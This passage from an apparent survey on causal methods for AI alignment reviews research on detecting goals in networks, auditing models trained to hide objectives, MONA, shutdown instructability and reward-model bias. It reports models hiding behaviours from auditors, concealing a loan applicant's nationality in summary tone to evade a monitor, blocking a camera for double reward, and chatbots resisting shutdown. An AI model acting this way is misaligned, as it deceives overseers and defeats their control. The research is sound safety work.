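To show that a network has a certain goal, researchers would need to find an internal variable that represents which outcome it pursues. In the coin game, the variable might have one value for the coin and another for the far end of the level. Changing the value should make the agent pursue the other outcome in levels it has never seen, by whatever route each level requires. An activation that only makes the agent turn right would seem to work in a level where the coin is on the right, but it would fail in others.

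The variable must also be separate from the agent's beliefs. If researchers overwrote the agent's representation of the coin's position, the agent might run somewhere else, but it could still be pursuing the coin and be wrong about where it is.

A network may contain a representation that matches the proposed goal without using it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap between having a representation and using it can be in language models. They compared a model's activations when it answered a question directly with those when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features with only a few active at a time, to measure how much the active features overlapped. They then deleted the shared features and recorded how much the probability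 of the model's answer fell.

Across five models and four sets of questions, a high overlap raised the chance of a high causal effect by an average of only 8% in relative terms, from about 50% to 54%. The shared features did matter, since deleting them usually had a large effect and deleting random features had almost none. But Wang and colleagues could tell little from the amount of overlap about how much the shared features contributed to a particular answer, and had to delete them to find out.

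The same problem affects classifiers used to detect goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses training a classifier on models' activations to tell whether a model is goal-directed. Such a classifier could be accurate even if the pattern it detects has no influence on what the model does.

### A network that looks for cheese

Alex Turner supervised an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The paper examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

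Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in the network's behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers used three distances in each maze to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby makes the network pursue it. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

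They then looked inside. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. By inspecting them visually, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze:

| Position of the cheese in the other maze | How often the likeliest move changed where the routes separate |
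|---|---|
| Different | 40% |
| The same | 11% |

The difference is evidence that the channels affect the network's choices mainly through the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they also carry other information. Mini and colleagues counted how often the network's choices changed. The 40% isn't a success rate, because two positions of the cheese can call for the same move. A full test of causal abstraction would compare each move with a causal model's prediction.

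They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top right corner, and sometimes the edit had no effect.

The researchers measured the effect as the average probability per step that the network would take the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

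Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar difference for the top right corner attracted the network to the corner when added, but had no effect when subtracted. Neither difference can therefore be used to both increase and decrease how strongly the network pursues a goal.

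These experiments are good evidence that an internal representation of the cheese's position helps determine where the network goes, but weaker evidence about its goal. Most of the edits changed where the network located the cheese, or whether it detected any, so they resemble changes to its beliefs. Mini and colleagues didn't find a variable that selects between the cheese and the corner.

Other agents may be harder to study. Arghal and colleagues later found that their language model agent encodes its map of the grid non-linearly, so a search for a single channel or direction could miss it. A more flexible mapping might find it, but that flexibility creates another problem.

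### Many explanations can fit one network

With a flexible enough mapping, almost any causal model passes the swap test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some set of activations that would produce any given output.

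To see why in the addition example, suppose the network actually computes y + z first. Its activations still differ for every input, so an unrestricted mapping can recover x, y and z from them. The mapping can then compute x + y itself and return activations that make the network output 12. The network passes the test even though the mapping computed x + y.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The causal model had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the accuracy reached 100% even on untrained language models with random weights.

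In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many competing explanations even without such powerful mappings. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

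The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 159 perfect matches between its activations and two candidate algorithms, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per part. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

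One reply is that many of these explanations would fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their mappings did badly on sentences with names that weren't in the training data, which suggests that the mappings had partly memorised the training names. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input, and on a network with random weights, would expose some false explanations.

Researchers can also allow only linear mappings. These matched the sentence-completion algorithm well only once the network had learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to prefer them: later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information. It adds that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small networks. But Sutter and colleagues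 couldn't justify the restriction formally, and even their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself.

Linear mappings can also produce false explanations, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. No other part of the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction in its activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping can choose a new direction halfway between this one and the neuron's. Replacing a masculine subject's value along the new direction with a feminine subject's value then makes the verb plural, so the model wrongly appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

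The researchers found similar false features in real models, including one in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to carry the 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping in the value from the second sum should change 91 to 81. A rotation couldn't do this reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. Two further checks suggested that the feature was false:

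- When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.
- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a real feature, the number of a sentence's subject, the two could be lined up.

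An auditor could make the same mistake about a goal. Suppose a model has one direction that records whether a situation looks like a test and an unrelated direction that makes it refuse requests. A mapping that joined the two would wrongly suggest that the model refuses harmful requests because it thinks it is being tested.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that several explanations are acceptable if they all help people predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the explanations agree about what the network will do. It doesn't help when the possible goals would lead to different behaviour in new conditions, since the reason for looking inside was to find out which goal the network has. For people who need a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify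 causally whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

### Looking for an objective that someone has planted

Researchers can check whether their methods find the right answer by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of making the model write the user's next message, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

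An audit of this kind is harder than a swap test in one respect, because the investigators have to think of the right explanation before they can test it. Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for AI agents to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem.

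They planted each behaviour in two ways, training copies of Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The weaker method used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. Some of the results were:

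| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

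Altering activations to increase honesty hurt the investigation because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. An intervention can thus create behaviour that the unaltered model doesn't have, which is also the danger with parasite features.

Internal tools were more useful in some individual cases. One model trained on documents had a hidden scepticism about proposed AI regulation. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with two of the tools that used a second AI. In the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri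 and colleagues conclude that the support built around a tool, such as the second AI, matters as much as the technique itself, though this may change as investigating agents become more capable.

These audits may be easier than finding a goal that arose during ordinary training. Teaching a model one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its representations, which can leave traces that are easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that tools which help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions. Audits without internal tools succeeded more often when the model tended to mention its bias (a correlation of 0.79), so a model that never mentioned its goal would be a harder test.

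Most of the behaviours in AuditBench also describe what a model does, not what it is trying to achieve. An investigator who discovers that a model flatters its users doesn't know whether it does so to win their approval, to keep them talking or out of habit. To find out, the investigator would have to change what flattery achieves and see whether the model stops.

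## Can an objective be designed so that harmful means bring no reward?

A model would have no incentive to flatter users for their approval if approval won by flattery earned no reward. Designers can try to build this into the objective before training instead of looking for harmful strategies afterwards. Penalising the harm is the obvious method, but it requires someone to define the harm. Nobody can specify which political opinions a recommender should leave its readers with, and few people would want a recommender that was rewarded for producing the "right" ones.

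### Leaving one effect out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They suggest removing the agent's reason to influence delicate parts at all. Readers' opinions are delicate because there may be no acceptable way to rank them. The market price of an asset can be delicate because the law may forbid traders to move it on purpose. The machinery that computes the reward is delicate because an agent that altered it could also disable the penalty for altering it.

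A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The agent scores each action a by

U_{a, Z_ā}

which is the utility that would follow if the agent took action a but the delicate state Z developed as it would have after some default action ā. In the recommender example, take the neutral post as the default. With opinions held at their neutral value, the neutral post wins by 1.0 to 0.9, so the recommender no longer has a reason to polarise anyone.

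To calculate this, designers need an estimate of Z that doesn't depend on what the agent does. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how Z usually changes by itself, or freeze Z at its present value. Two of the remedies for reward tampering described earlier are special cases of these methods. Having the agent plan as if its present reward function would always apply is a way of freezing Z, and having it use the reward function people would have given it under a safe policy is a way of simulating a trusted policy.

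Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. If it finds the person already in the river, it takes the short route. They showed this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, although the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person.

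Their other experiment simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. Every few steps, the simulation replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each recommender for this selection as if it had not influenced users' preferences, those preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing a user the same topic.

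The objective therefore removes the reason to manipulate people, but the same result can still occur as a side effect. If the polarising post won on immediate clicks alone, as in one of the earlier variants, the recommender would still choose it and polarise its readers. For the method to be safe, the delicate state also has to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions. But they also point out that the content someone finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them. Stability is very hard to prove, although a single example is enough to disprove it.

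Designers also have to know which path to exclude. If a recommender changed opinions through something missing from the model, such as whom readers talk to, the objective would still reward that influence. Even with the right graph, experiments alone can't generally identify a path-specific effect over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables would behave.

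### Cutting off everything that happens later

Designers who can't say which variable an agent might misuse need a less precise method, such as myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

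r_t + E[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …]

With MONA, it maximises only

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only so far as the overseer can see why an action would help. In the causal diagram, the method changes these paths:

- **Action now → later state → later reward:** cut.
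- **Action now → later state → later action → later reward:** cut.
- **Action now → approval:** kept, which means that the agent still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. It received high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

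In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality.

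The researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't, so nationality was causing the ordinary model's decisions. The ordinary model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English.

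The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model probably tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect two rewards. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and MONA agents didn't. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for neural-network agents from the data released with the original study:

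| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

These figures come from the original runs, so they don't amount to an independent replication.

### Where the approval comes from

The overseer in Camera Dropbox had unrealistically good judgement because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Adding noise made the agents less reliable, but they could still do well without cheating with a somewhat longer planning horizon.

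Using real outcomes to improve the approval is riskier. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and using its result as the approval for the first step. The hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards the right answer, which restored a path from the summary through a later decision to the reward. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. Even expert forecasts can make approval depend on outcomes again. If the overseer ran a prediction market, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why.

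Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings were run only once. Because the agent rarely achieved anything, it had few opportunities to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

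A MONA agent would still lose some capability even with a good overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. The method gives up such moves because it provides no way to distinguish them from harmful strategies that look just as strange. Designers can let the agent plan a few steps further ahead, which tends to improve performance but also to bring the cheating back.

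In early 2025, *MONA* advised developers to rely on better monitoring rather than use the method on the systems of the time, but warned that monitoring would eventually fail. AISI later found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows, which suggests that this advice will not hold indefinitely.

MONA doesn't address hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers are supposed to make the steps small enough to judge, but they may not know how much damage a very capable system could do in one step. Like every method that works on incentives, MONA only stops training from rewarding a strategy. A model that had acquired a long-term goal elsewhere, for example from the text used in its initial training, could still pursue it.

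### When does an off switch protect people?

If an agent does something harmful anyway, people will want to stop it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when their ability to do so protects them. They use a causal influence diagram with the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before anyone tries to stop it, H is the person's request, D₂ is the agent's response, S is whether the system shuts down, and U is the person's utility. A value of 0 for H or S means shutdown. D₂ and S are separate variables because an agent may comply with a shutdown request but be unable to shut the system down, having already handed its work to other programs that keep running.

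Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could talk users out of leaving, or open a new window after they close the old one. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. Whenever someone requests shutdown, the system and any helpers it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping would be better for them than continuing.
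- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

They prove that such a system has an expected utility of at least 0. A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient system does so. The result is therefore never worse on average than shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0.

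An invented example shows why each condition is necessary. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from continuing to talk to it and the other half lose 3:

| What the chatbot does | Users who benefit | Users whom it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | 1 | 0, because they stop it | 0.5 |
| Opens a new window when told to stop | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Persuades everyone to stay | 1 | −3 | −1 |
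| Makes itself indispensable, so that stopping it costs 2 | 1 | −2, because they stop it anyway | −0.5 |

In the last row the chatbot is obedient and its users are vigilant, but by the time they stop it the damage is done.

An alternative is a system that works out when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*, and together with caution it also guarantees a utility of at least 0. But a chatbot could satisfy it by manipulating users into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, then doing the opposite of what they say. The chatbot would end up doing what suits them, but only until someone changes their mind and wants it to do as it is told. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for people to do at least as well as they would by shutting the system down, even after their values and behaviour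 change, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. A system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cured cancer, and a vigilant person might have no reason to stop it, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The definition is easier to test than one based on intent because it concerns behaviour and its consequences. An auditor can press the shutdown button and observe how the system responds, although a system that recognised the test might respond differently in real use.

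### Which algorithms keep people in control?

Carey and Everitt then ask which training objectives would produce a shutdown instructable agent. In each case the guarantee depends on conditions that the objective itself doesn't secure:

| Objective | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Compensates the agent for the reward it loses by shutting down | The agent acts beforehand as if no request will come, so it may create helpers that nobody can stop |
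| Causal indifference | Adds the agent's scores for two imagined cases, one where someone requests shutdown and one where nobody does | The agent prepares to obey but has no reason to keep people well informed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Makes the agent maximise the person's real utility, which it has to infer | The agent may overrule people if it thinks they are mistaken or starts with wrong assumptions about what they value |
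| Constrained optimisation | Maximises any chosen reward among policies that meet all three conditions | Designers have to be able to measure vigilance and caution |

Causal indifference is a path-specific objective, with the request as the protected variable. The agent maximises

E[R | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)]

where R is its ordinary reward and R_S is a reward for shutting down. Since an intervention sets H in both terms, the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. It does gain by staying able to shut down, so it avoids creating helpers that it couldn't stop. But indifference to the request isn't the same as helping someone make a good one. If people failed to notice a problem, the agent would have no reason to tell them.

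Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, which works by construction as long as some policy meets the conditions. But the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could build a system to maximise it and would need an off switch much less. In practice, they would have to approximate the two conditions. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the person to support vigilance, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Nobody has shown that such methods come close enough, and the theorem requires people to be vigilant with probability 1.

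### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Even a system that only answers questions may need an off switch, because its answers change the world. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Developers who rewarded the forecaster whenever its announcements came true would be rewarding it for causing predictable disasters.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a training method meant to remove that reward. Their Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone would believe after starting from a given prior and updating correctly on a fixed set of data. Three rules are meant to leave its answers unaffected by any preference about their consequences:

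- **Nothing that happens after release affects the same training run.** Developers may add later events to the data for a future Predictor, but they may not choose between versions by looking at what each one's answers brought about.
- **The data separate what people said from what is true.** A web page becomes a record such as "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upwards". The claim itself becomes a separate variable whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. This is supposed to make human goals and deceptions in the text things to explain, not things to imitate.
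- **The Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention.** It can estimate how likely the bank is to fail given do(publish 5%), but publishing an answer tells it nothing about the past.

During training, therefore, no causal path runs from the Predictor's answer through the world and back to its score. MONA removes a similar path for actions, but it replaces the lost foresight with an overseer's approval, which the agent can try to influence. The Predictor's score depends instead on a fixed body of evidence.

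Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels throughout should not change how the training process behaves. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry is required of the training process, not of each Predictor it produces. A partly trained network will have lopsided errors, and a separate argument has to show that they are unlikely to add up to something dangerous.

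Another problem is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system publishes 5%, and a 90% chance if it publishes 90%. Both answers are accurate once published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, and whoever chooses determines how likely the bank is to fail. In this design, separate software makes the choice using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. The software also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

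### The assumptions that carry the argument

A dangerous Predictor would have to mislead the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by their distance from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice, so the safety case depends on the paper's reasons for thinking that both are small.

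Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 people, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are often far from independent. A Predictor with one wrong idea, such as that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in the paper's appendix, where they write that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely restricts.

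The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them indirectly, for their accuracy, if networks that pursue goals were also better at explaining data. Bengio and colleagues rely on such accidental correlations being weak, and suggest testing whether features of training, such as the size of the updates, predict which networks are dangerous.

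The argument also depends on the Predictor's answers having the intended meaning. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an AI that checks code learns to report what an engineer would say about a program instead of whether the program works. Separating claims from facts helps by giving those two questions different variables, but the data often contain only the claim. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will learn the intended meaning of the fact because a single fact can explain many claims, measurements and contradictions. They say that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network could have beliefs that it can't express in words.

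"Dangerous" here means dangerous according to the ideal posterior. If the data didn't reveal a hazard, the posterior wouldn't account for it, and a Predictor that released the harmful answer would still count as safe. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

The paper contains no experiments. It specifies what the program that relabels the data must achieve but doesn't provide that program. The design also rules out building the Predictor from an existing language model. To test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors, grouping them by their distance from the target, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

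## Can causal methods make learned rewards track what people value?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question a user might ask, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from people. Annotators see a prompt and two answers, and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

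P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88% chance of being preferred.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model π₀. The optimal policy is

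π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How length comes to earn reward

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, simulates preferences that depend only on an answer's content. A standard reward model that measures length exactly and content imperfectly still learns to reward length. A common cause can produce this result:

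length ← content → preference

Better answers tend to be longer, and annotators prefer better answers. Length does not itself cause the preference, so it would not help the reward model predict preference if the model could measure content perfectly. When the model measures content imperfectly, length provides extra evidence about content, so the model learns a false association between length and preference.

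Suppose, with invented numbers, that content has a variance of 1, and that length and the reward model's reading of content each equal content plus independent noise of variance 1. If the true reward is 2 × content, the best linear prediction of it is ⅔ × reading + ⅔ × length. Padding an answer by one unit therefore raises the predicted reward by 0.67, although no annotator would like the answer more. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of ⅔ more precise. In training with β = 0.1, the extra 0.67 multiplies the padded answer's probability, relative to the unpadded one's, by nearly 800.

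Annotators can also be biased. If they unknowingly favour longer or more flattering answers, these irrelevant features causally affect their labels. The reward model then predicts their choices correctly but still misjudges quality. Even a randomised experiment on the annotators would confirm that length affects which answers they prefer.

### Predicting preferences for new texts and new people

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, compare preference data to a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Developers observe a few such outcomes and want to predict the rest, including choices about texts that nobody has written yet. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions that make this possible:

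- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make about those texts.
- **No unobserved confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both which texts an annotator sees and what the annotator prefers.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.
- **Latent sufficiency:** a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, captures everything in the texts that affects preferences.
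- **Latent positivity:** every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

No dataset could cover every possible text, so in practice the last two assumptions have to replace positivity.

Confounding arises when users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about specialised topics and like detailed answers full of jargon, so expertise affects both the prompt and the preference (prompt ← expertise → preference). A reward model trained on their choices may learn that everyone who asks a medical question wants jargon. Assigning prompts at random would remove the arrow from expertise to prompt, but experts and other users would still want different answers, and a reward fitted to the average might suit neither group.

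Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested latent positivity on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a weighted sum of the two scores and varied the correlation between them in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary preference data already have this problem.

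Their other experiment concerned users' aims. Some simulated users cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often a user's prompts matched that aim. They compared a plain reward model with a causally motivated one, which learned a shared representation of the texts, discouraged it from revealing the user's aim, and scored each aim separately. Accuracy on mismatched prompts was:

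| Training prompts that matched the user's aim | Plain model | Causally motivated model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The causal design helped as long as the data contained some mismatched cases, but failed without them. Both models also received each user's aim as an input, but real datasets rarely record it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers ask annotators for their reasons and show them answers that differ in a single feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses such reasons to pick out the features that matter. Its method kept improving with more comparisons, while standard methods soon levelled off because the extra data reinforced their reliance on irrelevant features.

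### Penalising dependence on an irrelevant feature

Most developers have to work with the comparisons they already have. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a reward that would stay the same if an irrelevant feature, such as length, had been different. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the irrelevant feature.
2. Sort the answers into bins by that feature, for example from short to long.
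3. Measure how much the distribution of rewards differs between each pair of bins.
4. Train the reward model to predict annotators' choices while keeping these differences small.

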